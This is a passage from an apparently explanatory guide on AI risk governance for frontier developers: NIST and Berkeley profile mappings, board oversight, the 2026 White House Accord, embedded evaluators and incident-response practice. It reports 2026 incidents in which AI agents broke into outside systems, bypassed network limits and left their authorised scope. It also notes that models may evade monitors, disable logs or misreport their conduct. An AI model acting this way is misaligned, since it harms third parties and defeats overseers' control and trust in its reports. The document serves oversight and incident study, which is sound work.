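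The rule applies even if a company only has good reason to think it might have what the task requires. For example, a developer that suspects it could test for weapons knowledge can't avoid the duty by not trying.

### One model, three companies

Suppose a frontier developer sells access to a model. A chemistry software firm fine-tunes it, which means training it further, on the firm's own records of laboratory reactions. A contract laboratory then gives the resulting assistant to its technicians.

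The developer has the original training data and the model's weights, so it tests for dangerous capabilities and documents the model's knowledge limits. It also identifies and guards against foreseeable misuses. The Berkeley profile recommends that the developer publicly share as much as is reasonable about risks and incidents, including near misses, and give downstream companies whatever else they need.

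The chemistry firm has the reaction records used for fine-tuning, which the developer has never seen. Fine-tuned models often have capabilities that the original lacked, so the developer's reassuring result on chemical weapons may no longer hold. If the firm has changed the model substantially, it should consider following the guidance for original developers, including on tests that require access to the fine-tuning data. This would mean repeating the weapons tests on its own version.

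The laboratory knows its technicians and their work, so it manages the risks of that setting, asks its suppliers for information it lacks, and reports critical faults that could affect other customers. If a technician finds that the assistant will explain how to make a toxic gas, the laboratory can switch it off the same day. But only the other two companies can find out whether the fault came from the reaction records or the original model. If it came from the original model, the developer has to warn its other customers.

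Under the Berkeley rule, several companies can be responsible for the same task. That is sensible when a mistake would be serious, but each company may assume that another has done it. The chemistry firm might rely on the developer's published tests, while the developer regards the fine-tuned version as the firm's product. The rule doesn't settle who pays to repeat the tests or who is liable if nobody repeats them, so the companies should agree on this in their contract.

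The firm may also have nobody who can judge a chemical weapons test. The developer is then much better placed to run the test, and by Berkeley's own rule it should probably offer to do so.

### Executives and the Three Lines of Defence

Within the developer, responsibility begins with the executives. The outcome in Govern 2.3 is that executive leadership "takes responsibility for decisions about risks associated with AI system development and deployment". NIST does not specify which executive should decide or what happens to one who ignores a warning.

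The Playbook excerpts in the Berkeley profile offer a little guidance. Executives can declare the company's risk tolerances, support risk management and take an active part in it. More concretely, the Playbook recommends separating management of development from management of testing. This goes further than choosing testers who did not build the model, because testers and builders could still share a manager whose bonus depends on the launch date.

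Barrett and colleagues suggest considering the Three Lines of Defence for accountability inside one company, citing a 2022 paper by Jonas Schuett. The first line is the research team, because its work creates the risk. The head of research reports to the chief executive. The second line is risk management, which can include the legal, compliance, security and technical safety teams. It is led by a chief risk officer, who reports to the board of directors or its risk committee. The third line is internal audit, which can include an ethics board and reports to the board of directors or its audit committee.

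The main benefit of having the chief risk officer also report to the board is that the chief executive doesn't control all the information that reaches it. A chief risk officer who reported only to the chief executive could lose an argument without any director hearing about it.

If a frontier developer places its whole technical safety team under risk management, the team could end up checking its own work, because it may build safeguards as well as assess them. According to the profile, the chief audit executive is often part of the board's audit committee, where that person would help judge internal audit's own reports.

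### A disputed release

Suppose a developer plans to release a model in two weeks, but its uplift study on biological weapons is inconclusive. As in the earlier example, the average gain is below the 25-point threshold, but the confidence interval extends above it.

The head of research regards this as a pass and asks the chief executive to approve the release. The chief risk officer objects. Company policy requires a larger study after such a result, and the study would take six weeks. A competitor is about to launch a similar model, and the chief executive sides with the head of research.

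The chief risk officer takes the full results to the board's risk committee, which asks the chief executive why the company should depart from its policy. In many companies the dispute would end before reaching the board.

Internal audit checks whether the policy was in force, who decided to compare only the average with the threshold, and whether the committee received all the results. It does not rerun the study or give an opinion on biology. The auditors find that research staff chose the average after seeing the data and report this to the audit committee.

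The directors can now order the larger study, limit the release to a few vetted customers while the study runs, or accept the risk. Even if they accept it, the minutes will show who decided and what they knew.

The profile suggests who should report to whom, but it gives the chief risk officer no veto and doesn't specify whether a release must wait for the board. A board that meets once a quarter would respond too late. The company should therefore decide in advance that a formal objection from the chief risk officer suspends a release until the risk committee has answered. An internal audit after release would also be too late for published weights, which the company can't recall.

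### Officers, boards and staff at Anthropic and OpenAI

Developers' own policies have divided authority differently. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 gave the main decisions about dangerous capabilities and safeguards to the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer. If they decided to go ahead, they had to tell the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that elects some of Anthropic's directors and has no financial stake in the company. The officer at the time, Jared Kaplan, was also chief science officer, and the Three Lines of Defence would separate those roles.

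Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, an internal Safety Advisory Group made recommendations and the company's leadership decided. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversaw the process, and the board could reverse a decision. This is closer to the Berkeley arrangement, provided the committee hears about disagreements from the advisers themselves. Both companies revise these policies, so the current versions may assign authority differently.

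Employees also need a way to raise concerns when the responsible officer is part of the problem. For Govern 2.2, the Playbook recommends defining internal and external routes for escalating concerns about risk. Its questions for Govern 1.7 include whether the person who receives a concern has the authority to modify, limit or stop the use of the system. Anthropic's 2024 policy let staff anonymously report possible breaches to the Responsible Scaling Officer.

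A written channel helps little if employees are afraid to use it. In autumn 2026, OpenAI fired three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive company information, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. Balesni also said that former colleagues were afraid to speak. OpenAI disputed this account and said it was committed to working with independent safety organisations.

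Outsiders can't tell from these statements which account is right. But the dismissals could discourage other employees from talking to evaluators even if OpenAI's stated reason was true, because staff may not know which conversations are allowed. A developer can reduce this problem by stating in writing what employees may tell an evaluator without asking first.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord is voluntary and, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), one page long.

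The companies agreed to four "layers of controls and audits", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports the dates that officials and the companies set for some of the work at a meeting on 3 December. The table compares the layers with the Three Lines of Defence.

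| Layer of the Accord | Closest equivalent in the Berkeley profile | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Controls that monitor models' capabilities and behaviour during training and deployment, and keep them from hacking | Research team | Announce a process by 31 December 2026 and have minimum standards by 31 January 2027 |
| An internal team that makes sure the controls work and that staff fix any problems | Risk management | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
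| An independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls | Internal audit | Hire the auditor by 31 December 2026 |
| An independent board committee that oversees the work and receives reports | Board risk or audit committee | Aim to meet by 31 January 2027 |

The Accord is stronger than the Berkeley scheme in two ways. First, an outside auditor has less to fear from the chief executive than an employee does. Second, a single board committee hears from both the people who run the controls and those who check them, while in the Berkeley scheme the research team reports only to the chief executive.

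However, the committee's stated job is to oversee the controls and make sure the company fixes problems. None of the four clauses mentions delaying or stopping a release. In the disputed release above, a committee could comply with the Accord by asking for better safeguards in the next version while the current one went on sale.

The deadlines are also close together. A company that hires its auditor on the last permitted day will have only a month before its board committee is due to meet. At that first review, the committee may learn little more than whether the team and the auditor exist.

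The audits also have no common standard. Kumari pointed out in *US AI accord* that the Accord names no government-appointed auditor and no single testing method, although the signatories will meet regularly to develop standards. Two companies could therefore pass audits of very different depth.

Auditors have noticed the gap. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asked who would audit the AI auditors, and Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) argued that rules would stop careless auditors from undercutting careful ones. Both pieces come from people in the audit business, who would benefit from a larger market for accredited audits. The point about undercutting is still a good one, because a company that can choose any auditor has a reason to prefer a cheap and undemanding one.

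### The embedded evaluators

Earlier in September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had pledged to embed independent evaluators in the company. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. An embedded evaluator works inside a developer for weeks or months and can follow a model's training, but outside testers have often received only the finished model, shortly before release.

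The difference matters for accountability because many risks depend on a company's procedures as well as on the model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives two examples, which are whether a company monitors every place where it uses a model and how it responds to worrying behaviour. Testing a finished model can't show either, but an internal auditor would ask about both.

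Anthropic began with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. Anthropic explained in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it could not publish everything relevant to its safety work, since some of the information might help malicious actors or competitors. Evaluators can see that information and publish their conclusions.

Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't access customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents or its own practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR may publicly question those redactions as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted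 information.

Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in one of the company's risk reports and needs approval to publish. An intermediate level of access will let evaluators publish without approval, subject to redactions. Readers told that an "independent evaluator" has reviewed a model therefore need to know which terms the evaluator worked under.

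OpenAI announced its programme on 16 November. The four assessors and their initial work are:

- Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months, examining whether models try to subvert their own alignment or the company's controls. These terms are in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).
- METR is carrying out two assessments, one of alignment and one of monitoring, which focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.
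- Transluce is spending six weeks on site reviewing OpenAI's alignment tests, as it explained in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.
- Goodfire is analysing models during training. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, although it will also publish what it finds, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

Altman had promised "employee-like access", and several researchers thought the programme fell well short of that. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None had access to OpenAI's internal Slack. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any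 substantive conversation.

OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and they have a process for getting statements from OpenAI about what they learn informally.

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praised the choice of partners but argued that OpenAI was retreating from Altman's pledge. He noticed that the company had linked the programme to the Accord without mentioning the pledge. The programme may well satisfy the Accord, which calls only for an independent auditor or evaluator to assess the controls.

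The approved list is the most serious limit. In the disputed release, it would be hard to tell from a test report that research staff chose the average after seeing the data. An evaluator would probably learn this from an informal conversation with a colleague or from an old message. Apollo did secure the right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, so readers can at least find out what its team could not examine.

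### Boards under commercial pressure

Directors who oversee a frontier developer usually also want it to succeed as a business. A delay that protects the public may drive away customers and staff, and a board under that pressure can persuade itself that a risk is acceptable.

In the best-known conflict between a developer's board and its chief executive, OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. Most of the employees threatened to leave, and investors pressed for his return. Within days he was back, and most of the directors who had dismissed him had left the board. The dispute showed that a board's formal power to remove a chief executive may have little effect when employees and investors oppose the decision. It is only indirect evidence about release decisions, because it was not about the release of a particular model.

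In November 2026, California sued OpenAI. The state's attorney general, quoted by ITPro, said that the breach of the AI platform Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. He also alleged a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability". No court had ruled on these claims by early December. If true, they would suggest that a board safety committee was not enough.

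Outside evaluators reduce the problem without removing it. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) described an imbalance of power between evaluators and the companies they assess, as well as possible conflicts of interest. Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators, and an evaluator that publishes harsh findings may worry that the company won't invite it back.

Financial ties can make this worse. Anthropic named the consultancy Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for the work, and the two already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess. They are right, and developers could adopt this rule without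 waiting for a law.

Defenders of voluntary oversight reply that safety is also in a company's commercial interest. John Strand, who owns a security firm, is quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* as saying that models going rogue were "an actual business risk". That risk gives directors a reason to prevent accidents that would embarrass the company or bring lawsuits. The argument is less persuasive for a catastrophe whose cost would far exceed what the company could pay.

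METR's right to publish is a better answer because it doesn't depend on the directors' courage. A board can still ignore a finding, but customers, journalists and legislators can see that it did. But six people can examine only part of a frontier developer's work. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, another security firm, pointed out in the same article that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners.

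### Whether formal lines change decisions

Critics of formal oversight can also argue that it takes time and rarely changes the outcome. The larger study in the example would take six weeks, and it might only confirm that the head of research was right. If the chief executive always prevails, oversight adds only delay and paperwork.

Some of the delay is avoidable. The Playbook recommends involving legal, compliance and risk staff from the start of a system's design. A chief risk officer who had helped plan the uplift study could have asked for more participants months earlier, without causing any delay. The company can also reserve the full process for results close to a threshold.

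The worry that the findings will change nothing is harder to answer. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if their findings have little influence on decisions. Reuters reported that developers have presented evaluators as a way to work safely without slowing down, but slowing down may be the correct response if the evaluators find something serious.

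Developers seldom publish their internal disagreements about releases, so outsiders have little evidence on how often an objection succeeds. A company could collect that evidence with little effort by recording each formal objection, who decided it and whether the release changed. Its outside evaluator could then read the record. If the chief risk officer had objected to ten releases and every one had gone ahead unchanged, the board would have good reason to ask why.

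## Deciding to proceed or stop, and handling incidents

An objection to a release matters only if the company is prepared to stop work. NIST gives its plainest advice on stopping in the AI RMF's discussion of risk tolerance. If a system presents unacceptable risk, an organisation should stop developing and deploying it "in a safe manner until risks can be sufficiently managed". NIST's examples of unacceptable risk are significant harm that is imminent, severe harm that is already occurring, and catastrophic risks.

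In the first two cases the company is responding to an event, but in the third it has to stop because of a forecast or a test result, possibly while the product is working well and earning money.

Stopping "in a safe manner" also takes planning. A hospital may depend on a product built on the model, so cutting off access overnight could itself cause harm. An agent stopped halfway through moving a customer's records might leave them in a worse state than if it had finished.

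In AI 600-1, NIST turns this advice into a plan for halting, which the developer prepares in advance (GV-1.3-007). NIST doesn't list what the plan should contain, but the actions under Manage 2.4 cover some of it. Under these, the developer sets criteria for switching a system off, decides how staff escalate an incident that meets them, and prepares to tell the people affected why the system is being switched off and what they can use instead.

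This guidance mostly helps a company stop something it has already started. NIST wrote no generative AI actions for Manage 1.1, the subcategory on whether to proceed.

### Go/no-go decisions and staged release

Under Manage 1.1, an organisation also checks whether a system achieves its intended purposes. A model can achieve them and still be too dangerous to release. For example, the skills that make a model excellent at writing software might also make it excellent at breaking into networks.

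Barrett and colleagues turn Manage 1.1 into repeated go/no-go decisions before each major stage of work or major investment. The table shows how this might look for a hypothetical developer that scales up in steps and then releases its model in stages.

| Decision | Main evidence at that point | What the developer can still undo |
|---|---|---|
| Start a large training run | Tests of smaller models | Almost everything, though it may lose money on reserved computing time |
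| Add more computing power or data | Tests after the previous increase | It can return to the last saved version |
| Let agents work inside the company | Tests in a closed environment | It can withdraw their access, but can't reverse everything they have done |
| Offer the model as a closed service | Internal use and outside testing | It can restrict or withdraw the service |
| Publish the weights | Experience with the closed service | Almost nothing |

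The last row shows why the Berkeley profile puts publication at the end. Once people have downloaded the weights, they can copy the model and run it on their own machines, so a plan to halt deployment no longer works. The decision to publish is therefore the developer's last chance to follow NIST's advice to stop.

A decision to proceed shouldn't be permanent either. Under Measure 3.1, Barrett and colleagues advise developers to list in advance the events that would make them reassess a system, such as a safeguard not working as expected or a capability appearing years earlier than planned. A near miss in a critical system could be another such event, so they also ask in the profile whether the developer has procedures for spotting, analysing and sharing near misses, and whether it watches for those at other companies.

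If every small change needs a meeting of senior staff, people will start approving changes without reading the evidence. A developer can limit this by keeping reviews short for decisions it can easily reverse and putting most of its effort into reviewing internal use by agents, public release and the publication of weights.

### Anthropic's withdrawn pledge to pause

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed the company's pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. In place of the pledge, the policy relies heavily on Frontier Safety Roadmaps, which set out planned safety work, and on Risk Reports.

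The argument for the change is that the public is no safer if one company stops and a less careful rival builds the same capability a few months later. The company that stopped may also lose customers and researchers, and with them some of its influence over how the industry handles risk.

The argument against it is that every leading company can say the same about the others, in which case nobody stops. Each company also judges for itself whether its lead is significant, and it will find a rival most threatening when it is most eager to launch. NIST's sentence has no exception for competition. A developer that continued because its lead was small would depart from the AI RMF, even if it had good reasons.

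An unconditional pledge is still hard to defend if keeping it would let a company with worse safeguards take the lead. But that risk comes mostly from long pauses in development. It is a weaker reason to skip a two-week delay for a larger test, or to keep agents running after they have escaped their limits. A narrower pledge covering those cases would have burdened Anthropic much less than the one it dropped.

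Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, later proposed a way around the problem. In his September 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he called for the industry to coordinate on the pace of progress. If several companies slowed down together, none would lose its place by stopping. He also promised embedded evaluators in the essay. Anthropic committed to these on its own, since coordination requires other companies to take part.

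Anthropic and OpenAI both paused work within months of Transformer's report on the February change, so the report's headline, *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026), proved premature.

### The Hugging Face incident and the 2026 pauses

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI discovered on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). Fortune's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026) reports that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part.

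The timing is the worst part of the incident from a governance standpoint. Hugging Face had announced the attack four days before OpenAI traced it to its own agents, so OpenAI could not have warned the company in time. The attack also happened during an evaluation, and a developer that held its go/no-go meeting only before release would have had no set point at which to ask whether the evaluation itself was safe to run.

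According to Reuters, OpenAI said on 7 August that it could not rule out that its unreleased Astra model had reached the critical level of the company's safety framework, and it paused internal work on Astra that did not meet strengthened controls. On 18 August it announced that it had paused deployment-focused reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding results) for two weeks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) adds that the company held back its largest planned run of this kind until 28 August.

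After the restart, an agent in a training run got past a network restriction on 20 September and contacted an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI stopped that run and said it would also pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident that additional safeguards were in place.

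Later that month, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) says the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Of these decisions, this one comes closest to Manage 1.1 because the company acted on a test result before the public could use the model, whereas the August and September training pauses came after agents had already escaped.

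On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April. According to TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a misunderstanding with an evaluation partner left the test machines connected to the internet, although the models' instructions described an offline simulation. Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

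These pauses show that a frontier developer can stop expensive work without a law requiring it. They are weaker evidence that the companies have a reliable procedure for stopping. OpenAI's public condition for resuming was its own confidence, which outsiders could not check.

### The October 2026 practices

On 16 October, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published ten voluntary practices for such incidents in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). The document is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision, but companies that deploy such agents may also use it. CISA described the main concern as unreleased agents with reduced safeguards, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary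 SI incident practices*.

The practices follow five stages:

- **Prepare:** The organisation limits what agents can do, decides how to score incidents, rehearses its response and opens a channel through which outsiders can report problems.
- **Detect:** It defines each agent's permitted actions, watches for departures from them and checks that agents can't interfere with the monitoring.
- **Respond:** It shuts down the activity, pauses similar agents and keeps the evidence.
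- **Recover:** It verifies that the controls work before any agent resumes.
- **Report:** It informs affected parties, government and, where appropriate, the public.

The technical measures mostly restrict what agents can access and allow them to be stopped quickly. The agencies expect agents to find weaknesses often, so they don't advise relying on any single barrier.

### Control incidents and near misses

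The agencies introduce the term "SI control incident", where "SI" is the government's new word for AI. In such an incident, one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits their operator set to define the task or keep people in charge. These limits can be implicit, so an agent that spent company money without permission could cause an incident even if nobody had forbidden it.

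A near miss is an event that did not become a control incident but had a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of doing so. If a spending cap happened to block the agent's payment, the company would probably have a near miss to study.

Under this definition, the AI system is the source of a control incident, whereas cybersecurity usually defines an incident by its target, a computer system or its information. Both can happen at once, as they did at Hugging Face, but a control incident can also involve an unauthorised payment or the movement of a physical machine.

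An event can count as a control incident even if it harms nobody outside the company. NSA (2026) made this less clear in its press release, which described control incidents as actions with "real-world impacts" outside the user's intent. The agent in the earlier example, which switched off its activity log to finish a task sooner, would fit the published definition if the action was significant, but a manager who had read only the press release might leave it out. Developers should use the published definition because they need warnings like this disabled internal log before a problem reaches a customer.

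The word "uninstructed" excludes some serious events. The agencies treat an agent's actions as instructed when it obeys commands that an attacker hid in a web page, and they do the same for a model with a planted backdoor. According to National Law Review (2026), the distinction is whether the agent itself departed from its mandate.

The TechRadar article, by the chief operating officer of the security firm Mitiga, calls this a blind spot that matters to security chiefs whose organisations could become victims. The agencies' distinction is still useful for finding the cause, because an attacker's trick and a model's own tendency to break rules need different remedies. But it is a poor basis for deciding how quickly to react, because responders may not know in the first hour whether somebody planted an instruction. A sensible company would therefore shut the agent down in both cases and classify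 the event later.

### Severity, outside auditors and approval by leadership

Under practice 2.1, an organisation sets indicators, criteria and severity scores for incidents and near misses. The agencies mention the agent's actions and the impact on internal or external systems as factors. They offer no common scale and list severity scores as an area for future work.

The lack of a shared severity scale matters because some practices may apply only to incidents of a certain severity. Suppose agents at two companies each get into an unauthorised server and do no damage. One company scores the event as minor because nothing was lost, while the other scores it as major because the agent could have reached medical records. The second company investigates thoroughly and calls its executives, yet looks worse in any comparison. Until a shared scale exists, developers should publish their criteria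 along with their scores.

The agencies also advise organisations to have independent auditors and evaluators assess their protocols for control, monitoring and incident detection. An auditor might have noticed that the test machines were online before Anthropic's evaluations began. But the agencies don't say how often audits should happen or whether a bad finding should delay a run.

An organisation carries out a structured risk assessment before starting training runs, evaluations or deployments, and starts or resumes them only if senior leadership is satisfied with the level of risk. Evaluations now need approval just as releases do, which closes the gap that the Hugging Face incident exposed.

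One assessment may cover several runs, according to National Law Review. This is reasonable for repeated tests of the same model, but for a model still in training it could become an excuse not to reassess, since the version in the tenth run may have capabilities that the assessed version lacked. A developer can combine the practice with the Berkeley profile and repeat the assessment after each major increase in scale.

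### Recovery and reporting

After an incident, the organisation keeps the model's weights, the environment it worked in and records of the actions it attempted, including those the system rejected. People verify the key facts, and models from a different family cross-check them, which is a sensible precaution because a model may misreport its own conduct or that of a related model.

Before agents resume, the organisation confirms that its monitors, shutdown mechanisms and other controls work. It also checks that the strengthened controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying the recorded actions. It then documents the decision to resume and the residual risk it has accepted, and prepares a report on what happened.

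For incidents during training, the agencies recommend "training-safe recovery", which means responding without reinforcing the behaviour that caused the incident or making later misbehaviour harder to detect. For example, if developers penalise a model whenever a monitor catches it breaking a rule, the model may learn to avoid the monitor and keep breaking the rule.

The organisation first notifies the parties whose systems the agent compromised, including systems it only passed through on the way to its target. The organisation then meets its legal duties, such as any requirement to report a cybersecurity incident to CISA. After that, it voluntarily shares details of control incidents and near misses with CAISSI and the NSA's Super Intelligence Security Center. The agencies want these reports to explain why the agent took unsanctioned actions, which a list of compromised systems would not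 show.

The 2026 record suggests that notification needs the most work. According to the TechRadar article, four developers disclosed roughly 30 incidents between July and October, about half of which reached an outside party. OpenAI took 84 days to notify Australia of a breach, and a false tip an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police went undetected for 72 days. Google took about four months to confirm that its Gemini model had breached three companies. Many organisations keep logs for only 90 days, so a victim may have deleted the evidence by the time it learns of a breach.

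The author's further complaint, that the practices don't cover these victims, is partly unfair. The agencies address notifying victims and receiving their reports, but give them little advice on protecting themselves.

In slides for a NIST workshop, Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) separates three activities: continuously exchanging safety knowledge, formally notifying an authority after an incident, and containing the incident. The Forum, an industry body for AI developers, warns against deadlines too short for thorough analysis and against rules that could make sharing information accidentally trigger a duty to report. It also cautions that a reporting mandate does not replace the ability to respond to incidents.

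Those are fair points about detailed reports, but they don't justify waiting 84 days to tell an organisation that an agent has been in its systems. A developer can send a short warning as soon as it has good reason to suspect a breach, then follow it with the full analysis. The EU's Code of Practice and some laws set deadlines for reports to authorities, whereas the October practices only encourage them.

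Other developers may also learn very little from voluntary reports to CAISSI. The centre has stopped publishing its research, and a company that reports a near miss has no assurance that others will do the same. The agencies separately advise organisations to tell the public as early as feasible, where appropriate, so the company with the most to lose decides the timing.

### NIST's plans for further guidance

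NIST began this work at a workshop on 14 May 2026, two months before the Hugging Face incident. The White House's AI Action Plan had called for AI to become part of existing incident-response practice. Raunak and Cihon's slides for the workshop, *AI Incident Management* (2026), quoted the plan's aim of minimising the effects on critical services if AI systems fail.

NIST published its report on the workshop, Internal Report (IR) 8621, on 2 November. Participants had described several ways ordinary incident response falls short. An agent may be connected to many tools and services, so isolating one computer may not contain it, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. Investigators may also be unable to reproduce an incident, because the same model can behave differently in similar conditions, so they depend on records made at the time, which a cloud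 company or model provider may hold.

Participants wanted contracts to include audit rights, notice of incidents and promises to preserve evidence. In the earlier example, such terms would let the contract laboratory obtain the developer's records after its assistant explained how to make a toxic gas. But prompts and tool records may contain private information, so a developer needs to decide before an incident what to keep, who may read it and when to delete it.

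NIST's main plan is to update SP 800-61, its guide to cybersecurity incident response. According to MeriTalk, Part A would cover cybersecurity incidents involving AI systems, and a possible Part B would cover harm from misuse, malfunction or other unintended actions. Part B would be the bigger change because a model can produce dangerous advice without a security breach.

NIST also plans to examine its guidance on logs and information sharing, and to set up a community of interest that could hold exercises and exchange lessons. Task Group 8, a separate group in its AI consortium, will discuss agents' capabilities, monitoring and containment. ExecutiveGov reported that its members had already commented on the October practices. Their experience should make the guidance more practical, but companies that train these agents also have an interest in keeping it flexible.

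The plans have no deadlines. Senator Edward Markey took a different approach in September, proposing a bill to create a five-member federal board that would investigate major cybersecurity and AI incidents without regulating companies. The board could establish facts that a developer might prefer to leave out of its own report.

### Overruling leadership and permitting a restart

Suppose a developer's agents have broken out of an evaluation. The security team has repaired the controls, and the chief executive wants to resume because the pause is delaying a product. The chief risk officer thinks the repair is too narrow. Under the October practices, senior leadership must be satisfied, but the agencies don't specify whether one executive's approval is enough or whether an objection blocks the restart. They give neither the outside auditor nor CAISSI a veto.

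The AI RMF doesn't specify who decides that a risk is "sufficiently managed". A company can let the chief risk officer's objection suspend a restart, as it would a release, until the board's risk committee decides. Stopping should be easier to authorize than restarting, since a mistaken stop usually does less harm.

The evidence needed for a restart is harder to define. A successful replay shows that the new controls would catch the recorded incident, but the next agent may try something different. Suppose the developer also runs the same task 100 times under the new controls and sees no escape. If the runs are independent, it can be 95% confident only that the chance of an escape is below about 3% per run. With 1,200 agents, roughly the number in OpenAI's July evaluation, a 3% chance would mean about 36 escapes.

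To be 95% confident of fewer than one escape on average among 1,200 agents, the developer would need about 3,600 test runs without an escape. Even that many runs would give false confidence if the agents could recognise the test, or if one agent's escape helped the others. The developer could also resume with 20 agents instead of 1,200 and add more as the evidence improves, which applies the Berkeley advice on gradual scale-up to the recovery.

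Before the next incident, the company should write down whatever standard it chooses. An auditor could check whether the company had followed the standard if it specified a number of clean runs, a limit on how many agents may restart, and a named person with authority to refuse a restart.

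## Mapping NIST functions to developers' safety frameworks

The leading developers have already published policies, or frontier safety frameworks, on how they will assess and manage severe risks from their models. A company that also wants to use the AI RMF can compare its framework with NIST's outcomes in a crosswalk, a table that matches the provisions of one document to those of another. The crosswalk shows which outcomes still need work and which the framework already meets, so staff don't write the same procedure twice.

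### How to make a crosswalk

Whole functions are too broad to compare with a developer's safety policy, because almost any policy contains something that fits under Govern. Subcategories work better, though some contain two requirements and a policy might meet only one. To meet Measure 1.1, for example, an organisation has to choose ways of measuring its most significant risks and document the risks it can't measure.

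For each subcategory, the person making the table looks for the passage in the company's policy that serves the same purpose, and notes the version and section. Passages with similar wording can serve different purposes. For example, Anthropic's "noncompliance reporting" is a channel for staff who think the company has broken its own policy, whereas communicating incidents under NIST's Manage 4.3 is closer to telling a hospital that an AI agent has been in its computers.

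Each match then gets a grade of full if the policy meets the whole outcome, partial if it meets some of it, or absent if it has no clear equivalent. "Absent" describes only the document, since the company may keep the procedure somewhere else. Two people should grade the rows separately and discuss any differences, because many grades depend on how generously the grader reads a vague phrase.

The table also needs a note on what each match leaves out. Otherwise, a reader who sees "partial" can't tell whether the policy lacks a minor detail or the main safeguard.

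A table that starts from NIST's outcomes will show gaps in the company's policy but not in NIST's framework. Finding gaps in the framework requires checking each provision of the company's policy for a NIST equivalent.

### Existing crosswalks

The Berkeley group has a crosswalk from its profile to major standards and regulations. For version 1.1, Barrett and colleagues moved the crosswalk into a separate document and added the final EU AI Act and the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies made in Seoul in 2024.

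The Seoul commitments are the most useful of these for a frontier developer, because companies published or revised their safety frameworks to fulfil them. For instance, the companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds. The nearest NIST outcome is Manage 1.1, on whether to proceed with development or deployment. A developer could therefore map NIST outcomes to the Seoul commitments, and then map those commitments to its own safety framework.

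This shortcut can suggest false matches, however. If Manage 1.1 partly matches a Seoul commitment, and that commitment partly matches the company's policy, the policy and Manage 1.1 may have almost nothing in common. The developer should use the Berkeley document to find likely matches, then compare the NIST text with the policy directly.

In an early exercise of this kind, Ee and colleagues checked the July 2023 commitments for gaps against both the AI RMF and the stages of development. Using both helps because a list arranged by stage can omit work that runs through every stage, such as protection against insiders.

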